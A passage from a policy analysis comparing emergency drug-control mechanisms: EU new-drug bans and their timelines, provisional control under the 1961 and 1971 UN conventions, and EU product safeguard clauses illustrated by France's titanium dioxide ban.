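The European Union has no emergency listing for drugs. Its drugs agency can warn every member state about a new substance long before EU law restricts it, but an EU-wide ban requires a full scientific assessment. For the last three drugs the EU banned, the deadline for national bans fell about fourteen months after the assessment. Until that deadline, each country decides whether to restrict the drug.

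### From a seizure to a ban

The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) in Lisbon runs the early warning system. Each member state has a national focal point, an office that collects reports of new drugs from police, customs, laboratories and health services and passes them to EUDA. Norway and Türkiye also take part. Europol, the EU's police agency, adds police information about traffickers.

EUDA counts a seizure or a death as confirmed only after a laboratory has identified the substance. Cychlorphine, a potent opioid of the orphine family, first came to notice when Swedish police seized 0.96 grams of powder. EUDA's *Cychlorphine* (2026) reports that two methods confirmed the substance, including one that shows how a molecule's atoms are connected. EUDA then formally notified the other states on Sweden's behalf. It left three Norwegian customs seizures out of its analysis because no laboratory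 had confirmed them.

If the reports are worrying, EUDA can place a drug under intensive monitoring, which requires states to report new cases faster. The drug stays legal wherever national law allows it. The table shows how it can then be banned across the EU, with the deadlines set by a 2017 reform.

| Stage | What the law requires | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A state finds a new psychoactive substance | National focal points and EUDA | No fixed number of days |
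| Initial report | Concern that the drug "might pose health or social risks at Union level" | EUDA, on its own initiative or at the request of the Commission or a majority of states | Five weeks from its request for information |
| Risk assessment | The initial report suggests that the risks may be severe | EUDA's Scientific Committee, if the Commission asks | Two weeks for the Commission to ask, then six for the committee |
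| EU control | Significant use or availability, and life-threatening harm | The Commission, by delegated directive | "Without undue delay", then two months for Parliament and the Council to object |
| National control | The directive is in force | Member states | Six months |

The law requires stronger evidence for steps with more serious consequences. A possible risk is enough for a report, but a ban requires evidence that the drug can kill or seriously injure people. The periods in the table, plus the usual 20 days before a directive takes effect, would add up to almost a year even if the Commission adopted the directive on the day it received the assessment.

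A delegated directive is a law that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. Member states must make producing and trafficking the drug a crime under their own law. Each state may decide how to treat possession for personal use.

Few new drugs reach a risk assessment. EUDA was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2025, including 50 that states had reported for the first time that year (EUDA, 2026). Since 1997 the EU has completed risk assessments on 40 drugs, just under 4 per cent of the number being monitored. Most led to a ban, but a few, such as the 2000 assessment of ketamine, did not.

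The low share alone does not show that the system is failing. Many new drugs turn up in a few seizures and then disappear. The UN conventions cover some of the others, and the EU does not normally start its own assessment when the World Health Organization has already recommended control. But a drug can also be common in two or three countries and still be a low priority for the Union as a whole.

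### The reforms of 1997, 2005, 2017 and 2024

EU governments created the system in June 1997, when ecstasy-like drugs were spreading through European clubs. It covered only new synthetic drugs, and banning one required a unanimous vote by national governments in the Council.

In 2005 the Council widened the system to all new psychoactive substances, including natural ones, and replaced unanimity with a qualified majority. It also gave the agency twelve weeks for a risk assessment and gave states up to a year after the Council's decision to introduce a ban.

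The 2017 reform, which took effect in November 2018, moved the decision to ban a drug from the Council to the Commission. It also halved the time allowed for a risk assessment, to six weeks, and for national bans, to six months. Governments no longer have to vote for each ban, although the Council or Parliament can still block one.

In July 2024 the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction became the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) and gained a wider mandate. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness* (2025) describes the agency's new tools, which include a European Drug Alert System, a unit that assesses emerging threats, and a network of forensic and toxicological laboratories. The mandate strengthened the agency's ability to detect drugs and warn about them, but gave it no power to restrict them.

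### The temporary ban that governments did not adopt

The Commission had proposed an emergency power in September 2013. If a drug posed an immediate risk, the proposal would have let the Commission itself ban sales to consumers for up to a year while the agency assessed the drug. The Commission also argued that an EU-wide ban took at least two years under the 2005 rules, and that its proposal would cut this to ten months.

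The trigger for the ban was fairly demanding. It required deaths and severe health effects in several member states, along with evidence that the risk was considerable in scale. The ban would have stopped consumer sales but left industry and researchers free to use the substance. Like the British temporary order of 2011, it was aimed at suppliers.

The European Parliament backed an amended version in April 2014, but the proposal stalled in the Council, mainly over its legal basis. The Commission had relied on the EU's power to regulate the single market, so the law would have treated new drugs partly as goods with legitimate uses. Many governments, including Britain's, saw them as a matter for criminal law and feared that single market rules would prevent stricter national bans.

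In 2016 the Commission made a narrower proposal, which led to the 2017 reform. The reform sped up permanent control and confirmed that states could keep or introduce their own bans, so governments could still act quickly at home. It left out the temporary ban, which would have given them a way to act quickly together.

A similar power may return in the law on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. The EU's first precursor controls based on EUDA's assessments cover nine chemicals and apply from 18 September 2026, according to EUDA (2026). In November 2026 two parliamentary committees backed a wider law that would let a state temporarily restrict an emerging substance if it posed a serious or imminent threat. The Commission would then have three months to assess whether the EU needed to act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors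 in online trade*.

That design resembles the safeguard clauses in EU product law and would avoid the main objection raised in 2013, because national governments would impose the restriction. It is still a proposal. The Council has agreed its negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*, but has yet to negotiate the final text with Parliament.

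### Three cathinones, 2025–2026

The EU's most recent bans cover 2-MMC, 4-BMC and NEP. All three are synthetic cathinones, which sellers offer as "legal" replacements for MDMA, amphetamine and cocaine. States had reported rising availability and more poisonings by the time EUDA assessed the drugs. The dates below come from EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026).

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
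|---|---|---|
| EUDA and its Scientific Committee assess the risks | May 2025 | |
| The Commission adopts the directive | 14 October 2025 | About 5 months |
| The directive is published, after Parliament and the Council have had two months to review it | 23 December 2025 | 70 days |
| The directive enters into force | 12 January 2026 | 20 days |
| Deadline for national bans | 12 July 2026 | 181 days |

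All of this time passed after the scientific assessment. The two longest steps were the Commission's five months and the states' six. By comparison, Britain's temporary order on methoxetamine took effect 31 days after the government first asked for advice, before the full review.

The full delay was longer than fourteen months, but it cannot be calculated from EUDA's announcement, which does not give the dates when states first reported the three drugs.

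The EU also lists these drugs one at a time, which gives sellers an easy way around each ban. After it banned the cathinone 3-MMC in 2022, the EU had to begin a new procedure for 2-MMC, which has the same atoms but with one group in a different position. The American order that covered ethylone as an isomer of butylone avoided this problem.

The market for cathinones as a whole grew quickly. States reported 4.5 tonnes of imports and seizures in 2021, 27 tonnes in 2022 and at least 37 tonnes in 2023. Preliminary figures for 2024 exceed 48 tonnes. Most of the 2023 total came from a few bulk imports from India, so the figures are a better measure of large-scale supply than of how many people used the drugs.

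The directive made little difference in some countries. Croatia's drug list covers cathinones as a group, so all three drugs were already illegal there, according to 24sata's *EU proširuje popis droga, Hrvatska usklađuje zakon*. The health ministry only had to add a reference to the directive. But a list of this kind covers only the drug families it names. Croatia told EUDA in 2026 that it had no restriction on cychlorphine, which belongs to a different family.

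### The orphine opioids, 2024–2026

Nine new orphines have appeared on the European market since 2024. EUDA thinks suppliers may have turned to them partly because China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. In its 2025 annual report, EUDA had already warned that earlier Chinese controls on ten nitazenes might push the market towards other opioid families, and had mentioned orphines as a group to watch.

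Cychlorphine has caused the most concern. It shows how long the warning stages themselves can take.

| Date | Step | Days since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2024 | Swedish police seize the powder | 0 |
| 10 December 2024 | Sweden restricts cychlorphine as a product dangerous to health | 118 |
| 24 February 2025 | EUDA formally notifies the drug | 194 |
| 14 March 2025 | EUDA begins intensive monitoring | 212 |
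| 10 March 2026 | EUDA sends states an advisory on orphines | 573 |
| 13 April 2026 | EUDA decides to prepare an initial report | 607 |
| June 2026 | EUDA publishes the report | About 670 |

Sweden restricted the drug 76 days before EUDA issued a notification about it. EUDA began intensive monitoring only 18 days after the notification, but took another 13 months to decide to prepare the initial report.

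States have reported 31 deaths of people with confirmed exposure to cychlorphine. One was in August 2024, and the other 30 were between August 2025 and March 2026. The drug caused or contributed to at least 17 of them, and in four cases it was the only substance found. EUDA probably learned of some deaths only after they happened, since reports arrive late. The increase in reported deaths may partly reflect better testing, because the agency began sending laboratories reference samples of cychlorphine in October 2025.

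Better testing is unlikely to explain all of the increase. In Latvia, laboratories found cychlorphine in 10 of 181 used syringes collected in late 2024. A year later, preliminary results showed it in 111 of 200.

EUDA uses five criteria to decide whether to prepare an initial report: health problems, social problems, seizures, the drug's pharmacology and its potential to spread. Cychlorphine met all of them except social problems. Spirochlorphine, a related opioid that EUDA examined at the same time, met only the criteria for seizures, pharmacology and potential to spread. EUDA's *Spirochlorphine* (2026) describes one death with confirmed exposure, in which the drug's role was unknown, and two poisonings of the same person. States reported 15 seizures in 2025 but none in the first three months of 2026. This evidence would be weak grounds for a ban, but it was enough for an initial report,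 which doesn't impose any restrictions.

Both initial reports went to the Commission, which decides whether to request a risk assessment. Euronews's *Synthetic opioids* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the EU had "fast-tracked" the two drugs into assessment. EUDA more cautiously called them "under EU investigation" and concluded that a risk assessment of cychlorphine "could" follow. Neither drug was under EU-wide control in autumn 2026. If an assessment had finished that September and the later steps took as long as they did for the cathinones, states would have until about November 2027 to introduce bans. Britain's temporary order on seven orphines will have expired by then.

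### What a temporary ban might have added

By March 2026 cychlorphine had been linked to deaths in four member states, so it might well have met the trigger in the 2013 proposal, but spirochlorphine, with one death, would not have.

Even for cychlorphine, the benefit of an EU-wide ban is uncertain, because the countries with the most cases had already acted. The eleven states that restrict the drug reported 30 of the 31 deaths and 223 of the 227 seizures within the EU. An EU ban would have changed the law mainly in the other sixteen, which had reported few problems.

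The low figures for cychlorphine in the other sixteen states could be misleading, because police and laboratories may look less hard for a drug that is legal. A country with few deaths can also supply other countries. A Dutch buyer received cychlorphine in an envelope with Greek stamps, and Norwegian customs traced three suspected shipments to Greece, which has no restriction on the drug. Those four cases don't establish that Greece is a major source, but Sweden and Estonia cannot stop sales in Greece by changing their own laws.

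A ban also might not have stopped use. Latvia controlled cychlorphine during 2025, and more than half of the syringes collected there at the end of that year still contained it. It is impossible to say whether the ban reduced use without knowing how many syringes would have contained the drug had it not been banned.

### What warnings achieve without a ban

Warnings help laboratories first. Some laboratories do not routinely test for cychlorphine, so a hospital or coroner can miss it. EUDA has sent reference samples to most of the national laboratories in its network, which lets them compare an unknown powder with the real drug. This better informs later decisions, including whether to ban the drug.

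Governments also use the information to act on their own. Seven states controlled cychlorphine between 113 and 344 days after EUDA's notification, from Lithuania in June 2025 to Estonia in February 2026. This timing is consistent with early warnings speeding up national bans, but it doesn't prove that they do, because Estonia had its own evidence, with 24 of the 31 deaths, and some states may have acted because of a neighbour's ban or a wider update of their lists.

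Sellers sometimes withdraw a product after a warning. In September 2025 a German was poisoned, probably by cychlorphine, after taking a tablet that an online shop had sold as a benzodiazepine-type sedative. The tablets went off sale after reports of poisonings. EUDA gives no date for the withdrawal, so it could also have been a response to Germany's ban in October.

The evidence is weakest for the people who take the drugs. Thomas Kerr and colleagues interviewed 18 people who injected heroin in Vancouver after a public warning in 2011 about unusually strong heroin. Nearly all had heard the warning, but nearly all said they had not changed how they used the drug, and many had gone looking for the stronger heroin. The sample was small, and the drug was familiar to them. Someone who thinks they are buying a sedative may react differently on learning that the tablet contains an opioid.

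A warning can also help people who do not change their behaviour, provided that someone nearby can treat an overdose. Doctors expect naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to work against cychlorphine, though there is little clinical evidence on its use against cychlorphine specifically. Nineteen European countries had take-home naloxone programmes in 2025. EUDA has not published a comparison of places that did and did not receive its alerts, so nobody can say how many deaths the alerts prevent. Its Scientific Committee called the early warning system a "key instrument" for preparedness in EUDA (2025), but this was an expert opinion and the committee did not measure the system's effect.

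The stronger argument for warnings is that a mistaken one does little harm. If EUDA warns about a harmless substance, laboratories waste some time and the public may take the next alert less seriously, but nobody is imprisoned and no research stops. The agency can therefore act on evidence as thin as it had for spirochlorphine. A warning also gives suppliers no legal reason to alter the molecule, whereas bans encourage what EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) calls a "reactive replacement strategy".

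Warnings are also useful after a drug is banned. In July 2026 the Danish health authority warned the public about cychlorphine, which laboratories had found in an autopsy and in a separate seizure, according to B.T.'s *Sundhedsstyrelsen advarer om stærkt opioid fundet i Danmark* (2026). Denmark had already restricted the drug. The first message on EUDA's new alert system, in 2025, was about hazardous pesticides in North American cannabis, a danger that listing cannabis as a drug does not remove.

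## Provisional control in the UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971

The UN drug conventions included an emergency power long before Britain or the United States had one. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order every party to control a new drug while the World Health Organization (WHO) is still assessing it. The Commission considered such an order in 1981 but decided against it, and there is no sign that it has ever issued one. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 gives the Commission no such power and provides only for governments to consider acting themselves.

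### The two texts

Under both conventions, the process starts when a government or the WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General of a drug that may need listing. The Secretary-General passes the notification to all parties and to the Commission, and also to the WHO if a government sent it.

Article 3(3) of the 1961 convention requires the parties to examine whether to apply Schedule I controls provisionally, and it lets the Commission decide that they must. Article 2(3) of the 1971 convention, as printed by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993), contains only the first provision. The parties "shall examine" the "possibility of the provisional application" of controls, so a government that examines the evidence and applies no provisional controls has complied.

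| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| When provisional control comes up | The drug is not yet in Schedule I or II | The notification suggests that the drug belongs in Schedule I or II |
| What each government must do | Consider it | Consider it |
| Can the Commission require it? | Yes | No |
| Which controls apply | Those of Schedule I | Those of Schedule I or II |
| Vote needed for the final listing | Simple majority | Two-thirds, or 36 of 53 members |
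| Can a government opt out of the final listing? | No | Partly, in exceptional circumstances and with written reasons |
| When provisional control ends | When the Commission makes its final decision | When each government chooses |

Schedule I of the 1961 convention is less severe than the American Schedule I. It includes morphine and fentanyl, which doctors prescribe every day, and its main controls are licences, records and permits for each import or export. A provisional order on a new opioid would therefore not have ended its medical use. Schedule I of the 1971 convention is much closer to a ban.

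The 1961 power is an exception to the Commission's normal dependence on the WHO, because a provisional order would bind governments before the WHO had made any findings. The Commission can change the 1961 schedules only in line with a WHO recommendation, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2020)814* (2020) notes, although it can also reject the recommendation. According to the UN's official commentary on the convention, the Commission should in principle accept the WHO's chemical and pharmacological findings.

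The 1971 negotiators probably left out the power to impose binding provisional control to protect the pharmaceutical trade. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014), a critical account from two drug policy organisations, attributes the treaty's generally lighter controls to industrialised countries lobbying for their drug companies. Many of the drugs were sedatives and stimulants that those companies sold as medicines. A binding provisional order could have disrupted sales of a profitable medicine before any scientist had reviewed it. The two-thirds vote and the opt-out also protect the companies' interests. Respect for the WHO's science may have been a second motive, since the official commentary on the 1971 convention describes the WHO's scientific assessments as "determinative". But this does not explain the difference between the two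 treaties very well, because the 1961 commentary also calls for such respect.

### A notification under each convention

Suppose a government notifies the UN of a new opioid in January. Under the 1961 convention, the case could go as follows:

1. The Secretary-General circulates the notification, and each government considers whether to control the drug at home.
2. The Commission meets in March and votes on a provisional order. If the order passes, it binds every party, including those that voted against it or have no seat on the Commission.
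3. The WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the drug, for example in October, and the WHO sends the Commission its recommendation.
4. The Commission votes on the permanent listing the following March. The provisional order ends with that decision. If the Commission lists the drug, permanent control replaces it.

The 1971 convention has no second step for a new stimulant. Governments that want early control must introduce it under their own laws, while others can wait for the final vote. Even after that vote, a government can opt out of some of the controls. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance, can respond with measures as serious as suspending the country's trade in such drugs.

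A provisional order under the 1961 convention has no fixed end date, which is a weakness because the Commission can postpone its final decision. In 2007, for example, it chose not to vote on looser controls for dronabinol, a cannabis-type medicine listed under the 1971 convention. The WHO's expert committee has also postponed its regular meetings for as long as six years for lack of money. A provisional order made at the start of such a gap could have lasted six years without a review.

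A government that objected to a provisional order would apparently have no appeal. The 1961 *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* lets parties ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review a decision that changes a schedule, but a provisional order does not change one. Article 3(9) also rules out the treaty's other review procedure. American law similarly bars direct challenges to a temporary scheduling order, but that order expires.

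### Pentazocine and mephedrone

The 1981 case concerned pentazocine, an opioid painkiller. According to Hallam and colleagues, who rely on a paper by the secretariat of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a binding provisional order under the 1961 convention was seriously discussed, but the drug went through the ordinary procedure and was under control by 1984. The Commission's *Report on the Twenty-Ninth Session* (1981) lists seven formal decisions from that February on listings and exemptions, none of which imposed provisional control.

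The caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Pentazocine ended up in Schedule III of the 1971 convention, so an order under the 1961 convention would have applied the wrong treaty's controls to a medicine in ordinary use. The Commission then held regular sessions only every two years, so without a special session it could not have corrected the mistake until 1983.

The second case is mephedrone, a synthetic cathinone. Britain notified the UN on 23 January 2014 and asked for provisional control under the 1971 convention. British officials described the request as a "pathfinder", or test case, according to CND Blog's *CND Day 1* (2015), a set of informal notes on the Commission's meetings.

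| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2010 | Britain puts mephedrone in Class B |
| Late 2010 | The EU requires all member states to control it; eleven already do |
| 23 January 2014 | Britain notifies the UN |
| March 2014 | Britain tells the Commission about its request |
| February 2015 | India introduces national control |
| 13 March 2015 | The Commission lists mephedrone |

The UN listing came 414 days after the notification and almost five years after Britain's own ban took effect under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2010*. The request was not binding, but it may have had some influence on India, which imposed its ban during the waiting period, reported few harms at home and explained the ban as a matter of "shared responsibility". Many European countries had acted years earlier because of the Council of the EU's decision, which mentions eleven bans already in place.

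Britain originally asked for Schedule I, the strictest in the 1971 convention, but accepted Schedule II after the WHO recommended it. A government that had followed the original request would have applied tighter controls than the final listing required, as the United States later did with bromazolam.

British officials also cited a two-thirds fall in reported use between 2010/11 and 2012/13 as evidence that their national ban worked. Hallam and colleagues reject this claim because fashions in new drugs change quickly and users may have moved to something else.

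That history ends in 2014, so it cannot rule out later uses. But the listings announced in 2015, 2020, 2025 and 2026 all followed WHO recommendations. At a Commission meeting in 2024, a speaker still described provisional control as an option to explore, which suggests it had not become regular practice.

### Why governments have not used the power

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) explained in 2013 that the 1971 convention does not let the Commission impose provisional control, so at most it could pass a resolution asking governments to do so. That is correct, but it explains only part of the record, because fentanyl variants and nitazenes fall under the 1961 convention, under which the Commission could have issued binding orders.

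Infrequent meetings are a better explanation. The WHO sends its recommendations to the Commission once a year, according to WHO (2020), and the Commission normally votes in March. According to an official notice reposted by vLex, the expert committee reviewed one substance in June 1998, but the Commission could not consider it until March 1999.

However, the Commission can also act when it reconvenes in December. In December 2017 it heard the WHO's recommendations on 12 substances, including several fentanyl variants, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends 12 substances for scheduling* (2017). It could have ordered provisional control of the opioids then, but it waited for the ordinary vote in March.

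Article 3(3) is most useful when a government reports a drug that the WHO has yet to assess. In recent rounds, however, the WHO has usually reviewed drugs first and then notified the UN with its recommendation attached. The Commission voted on the two nitazenes listed in March 2025 less than four months after the WHO's recommendation. It was ready to vote on permanent control by the time it could have voted on a provisional order.

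**Lack of evidence** slows the expert reviews, but it should make provisional control more attractive, because that power exists for cases where evidence is incomplete. In CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), another set of informal notes, a WHO official complained that governments supply too little data and that his staff had shrunk dramatically. Both problems make it harder to complete a review after a provisional order, which is a reason for caution because an order with no fixed end date depends on someone finishing the review.

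Fear for medical supply is a serious reason against provisional control in some cases. In March 2014, China proposed putting ketamine in Schedule I of the 1971 convention. The proposal arguably obliged governments to consider the strictest controls on an anaesthetic that 70 of 74 countries in a WHO survey used in treatment. In many poor countries, it is often the only anaesthetic available. In 2006 and 2012, the WHO had advised against listing ketamine, and it had warned that control could limit emergency surgery. The Commission postponed its discussion of the proposal in 2015, according to UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs places 10 NPS under international control* (2015).

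But neither mephedrone nor the nitazenes had a medical use. If medical supply were the main concern, the Commission could have used provisional control for such street drugs and left medicines to the ordinary procedure.

**Faster national action** explains more of the record. A country with a serious problem can ban the drug itself without first persuading 26 other members of the Commission. An Indonesian official said at the 2024 meeting that his health ministry often adds a substance to its list within a month. International control helps such a country mainly by subjecting suppliers elsewhere to the same rules, but the governments that would have to introduce those rules often see few cases at home and have little reason to hurry. National action is not always faster, however, as American officials took longer than the UN to control the two nitazenes.

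The Commission's calendar and national action together probably explain most of why provisional control goes unused. The countries that most want quick control have already acted at home, and the others can usually wait for a WHO recommendation without missing a Commission vote. The evidence is circumstantial, because governments rarely explain why they did not propose a measure.

### What the UN bodies do instead

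The WHO can shorten the wait by reviewing the most dangerous drugs quickly. Its experts met from 6 to 10 November 2017 and announced their recommendations a month later. They reviewed carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid made for sedating large animals, and the Commission listed it in March 2018, about four months after the review. That is fast for a permanent treaty listing, but the four months don't include the time carfentanil was already on the illicit market.

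UNODC collects reports of new psychoactive substances through its Early Warning Advisory. According to CND Blog, UNODC had over 540 substances on record in December 2014, reported from 95 countries and territories. By the 2024 meeting, it was monitoring 1,259 substances from 147 countries and territories. Over the preceding ten years, the Commission had listed at least 83 compounds on the WHO's advice. The advisory helps the WHO decide what to review first, and governments can use the reports to justify their own bans.

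If the expert committee finds too little evidence to recommend control, it can keep the drug under surveillance and review it again. Surveillance places no burden on researchers or manufacturers, but it doesn't restrict sales either.

The INCB runs similar networks for precursors. Governments can share information about suspicious shipments and seizures through its precursor communication system, and they can warn each other before exporting a chemical that is not on any treaty list. The INCB also keeps a special surveillance list of such chemicals that companies should watch for, so a company can refuse a suspicious order even though no law requires it to.

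Voluntary restraint in this system dates back at least to 1981, when the Commission recommended a resolution inviting governments to "voluntarily refrain" from exporting certain medicines in amounts beyond the importing country's likely needs. This can work in legal trade, where exporters have licences and reputations to lose. It is of little use against laboratories that make nitazenes, because those still making them would not comply.

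The INCB has also proposed listing groups of related precursors before traffickers use them all. An INCB official explained in 2024 that seven fentanyl precursors were by then under control, but that traffickers could switch to another chemical each time one was listed. Brazil uses group listings domestically. It first asks chemical associations about legitimate uses and can add exemptions later without changing the law. A well-chosen group reduces the need for an emergency procedure, though the fentanyl class order shows how hard it is to review the group's members afterwards.

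The most troubling substitute for a provisional order is pressure on governments to control a drug when the WHO has declined to recommend control. The Commission urged national controls on ketamine in a 2006 resolution, and the INCB repeated the call in its reports for 2007 to 2009. A 2012 WHO review noted that this may have led in practice to international control "without any scientific assessment". A formal provisional order would at least have required a vote and a WHO review. The resolution and the INCB's appeals could restrict access to a medicine while leaving each government responsible for the decision.

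### Proposals to revive provisional control

In 2014 the Commission's secretariat suggested considering provisional control as a response to the growing number of new drugs. It also proposed better data collection and a clearer timetable for reviews. The British mephedrone request tested the idea that year, and Hallam and colleagues expected more requests to follow. They warned that provisional control bypasses the scientific review and could turn what they called "regulatory panic" into policy. They wanted governments to fund the WHO's expert committee properly and the Commission to publish its criteria for rejecting scientific advice.

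The Commission chose to start by improving the evidence for listing decisions, with a 2023 resolution on better information-sharing (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2023). Better information-sharing could shorten reviews, but the resolution does not create a way to restrict a drug before its review is finished.

The idea came up again at the November 2024 meeting, raised by a panellist who was apparently from the United States, though CND Blog's notes are unclear about who was speaking. The panellist complained that international listing is reactive and takes months to a year at best. The speaker proposed exploring the provisional powers in both conventions, especially for new synthetic drugs, but conceded that the treaties give few details on how to apply them. An American delegate later read out a statement that provisional or national measures could fill the gap while governments waited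 for evidence.

Martin Jelsma, who co-wrote the 2014 critique, objected at the same meeting to speeding up a system he considers badly founded. He argued that the Commission almost always adds drugs and rarely removes any, and that its treatment of older drugs such as coca has never had a proper scientific basis. His argument is a fair warning about mistaken permanent listings, but it is less persuasive against a short order on a potent opioid with no medical use, provided the order ends.

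The Commission still used the ordinary procedure in March 2026, when it listed two more nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid on the WHO's recommendation, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026).

### An emergency power with an annual meeting

The binding power under the 1961 convention can save little time, as a simple calendar shows. The calendar assumes that the Commission votes only in mid-March and that the expert committee meets in October and needs about four months to prepare a review. The last column assumes that the number of people using the drug doubles every three months.

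| Notification | First possible provisional vote | Ordinary vote | Time saved | Growth in users before the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2027 | March 2027 | March 2028 | 12 months | 1.6 times |
| Mid-May 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 | None | 10 times |
| Mid-September 2027 | March 2028 | March 2029 | 12 months | 4 times |

The power is valuable for a drug notified in January, when the next vote is soon and the review is far off. For mephedrone, the Commission could have used such a power in March 2014, a year before the listing, if the 1971 convention had contained a binding one. For a drug notified in May, the power saves no time, and the number of users would have grown tenfold before the Commission could act under either procedure.

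Extra meetings would help, and the December session already provides one. A committee that could vote by correspondence would be faster still, just as Britain saves time in urgent cases by consulting only one member of the advisory council. But an international order binds governments that had no part in the decision, so they would probably want protection in return. The 1961 convention sets no fixed expiry date for such orders and gives no clear right of appeal, so governments have good reason to be wary of a faster vote.

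## EU safeguard clauses: national bans pending collective review

A safeguard clause in EU product law allows a member state to restrict a product on its own territory while the EU institutions decide whether to extend the restriction to the whole Union or end it. One government can therefore act first, whereas a provisional order under the 1961 drug convention requires a decision by a commission that usually votes once a year. France has used safeguard clauses to restrict a food colouring, a genetically modified maize and, in January 2026, imported food with pesticide residues. The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for AI systems.

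### Why one state cannot normally ban a product

The EU's single market depends on common product rules. Once the EU approves a food additive, companies can use it in food sold in all 27 countries, and a government can't keep that food out just because its own scientists judge the risk differently. Without this rule, a Belgian sweet maker might need a separate recipe for every country. But a government that discovers a danger may have to wait for the others before it can protect its own population. New drugs are an exception, because EU law leaves states free to ban them.

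Article 114(10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (European Union, 2020) requires common market rules to include a safeguard clause "in appropriate cases". The clause must let states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, such as protecting health, subject to EU control. A state that wants a lasting exception must use another procedure in the same article, under which the Commission normally has six months to check that the national rule is not "a disguised restriction on trade".

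The safeguard clause for food is in the General Food Law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). It works as follows:

1. A government officially tells the Commission that it considers emergency measures necessary.
2. Under Article 53, the Commission must act for the whole EU if a food is evidently likely to pose a serious risk that national measures cannot contain. It can suspend sales or imports, or attach conditions to them.
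3. If the Commission has not acted, Article 54 lets the state adopt its own interim measure. The state must immediately inform the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission has 10 working days to bring the measure before a committee of member states, which considers whether to extend, amend or end it.
5. The state may keep its measure until the EU adopts one.

The Commission usually also asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a scientific opinion. This separates the review from the decision to restrict, whereas the American DEA reviews its own temporary orders. But the 10-day deadline applies only to starting the discussion. Article 54 sets no deadline for the collective decision and no expiry date for the national ban.

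### Titanium dioxide, 2018–2022

Titanium dioxide, labelled E171, is a white pigment used in sweets, pastries and ready meals. Some of its particles are nanoparticles, which may behave differently in the body from larger ones. EFSA reviewed E171 in 2016 and found no concern at the amounts people ate, but it asked for better data on particle size and effects on reproduction.

A 2017 study by Bettini and colleagues raised the possibility that the food additive E171 contributes to colon cancer. France's food safety agency, ANSES, examined the study and saw no need to reopen EFSA's opinion, according to *Titanium dioxide (E 171)*, a 2019 presentation by Lodi, a member of EFSA's additives team. The French government still asked the Commission in February 2018 to suspend the additive across the EU. That year EFSA assessed the Bettini study and three others and decided they did not justify a new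 review. A French law of October 2018 nevertheless called for a suspension, which the government ordered in April 2019.

| Date | Step | Time since France's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2019 | France notifies the Commission of its order | |
| 13 May 2019 | EFSA stands by its earlier opinions, and the member states discuss the order | 17 days |
| 1 January 2020 | The French suspension takes effect | 8 months |
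| 6 March 2020 | The Commission asks EFSA for a full reassessment | 10 months |
| 6 May 2021 | EFSA concludes that it can no longer consider E171 safe in food | 24 months |
| 8 October 2021 | The member states' committee backs an EU ban | 29 months |
| 14 January 2022 | The Commission withdraws the authorisation for food | Almost 33 months |
| 7 August 2022 | Companies must stop putting newly restricted food on the market, apart from existing stock | 39 months |

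EFSA's reassessment took 14 months, less than half the time between France's notice and the EU's decision. The Commission had waited for a reproductive toxicity study before requesting it. Most member states also wanted to wait for the study, and few supported extending the French ban, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2020). The National Law Review's *European Food Safety Authority Responds to French Ban of Titanium Dioxide* (2019) reported concern that one state had reversed an EU safety finding within a year. Consumer and other civil society groups sided with France in a letter to the Commission, BEUC's *Civil society organisations demand the removal of E171* (2019).

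EFSA changed its assessment in 2021 partly because it had new data and stricter methods for assessing nanoparticles. It also considered older studies on titanium dioxide nanoparticles that it had not treated as relevant in 2016. It could not rule out that E171 damages DNA, so it could not set a safe daily intake.

EFSA did not show that E171 harms people, although the result seems to vindicate France. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022) gave companies six months to adjust because EFSA had identified no immediate health concern. Under EU law, an additive can lose its authorisation simply because nobody can confirm that it is safe, and this is what happened to E171. An emergency measure requires evidence of a serious risk, a standard that E171 may not have met.

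France had explained its order in similar terms. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government said it was acting out of precaution because the evidence was inconclusive. It particularly wanted to protect children, since many sweets contained the additive. The order also took effect eight months after it was issued, which makes it hard to call the danger urgent.

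The EU review began before France banned E171. The Commission had called for the missing data in January 2017, more than two years earlier. The ban may have added pressure, but the EU might have reached the same decision without it. The ban's clearest effect was to make food makers stop using E171 in products for France about two years before they had to stop in the rest of the EU.

An early ban on titanium dioxide in food caused relatively little disruption because food makers could do without a colouring. But the European Medicines Agency warned that requiring its replacement in medicines would almost certainly cause significant shortages, so the Commission did not ban that use. The Medicine Maker's *EU maintains use of titanium dioxide in medicines* reports that more than 91,000 human medicines contain it.

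France renewed its suspension for another year from January 2025, according to Baker Tilly's *E171*, a consultancy's news page. By then, the EU ban that removed the need for a national measure had been in force for almost three years.

### MON 810 maize, 2007–2016

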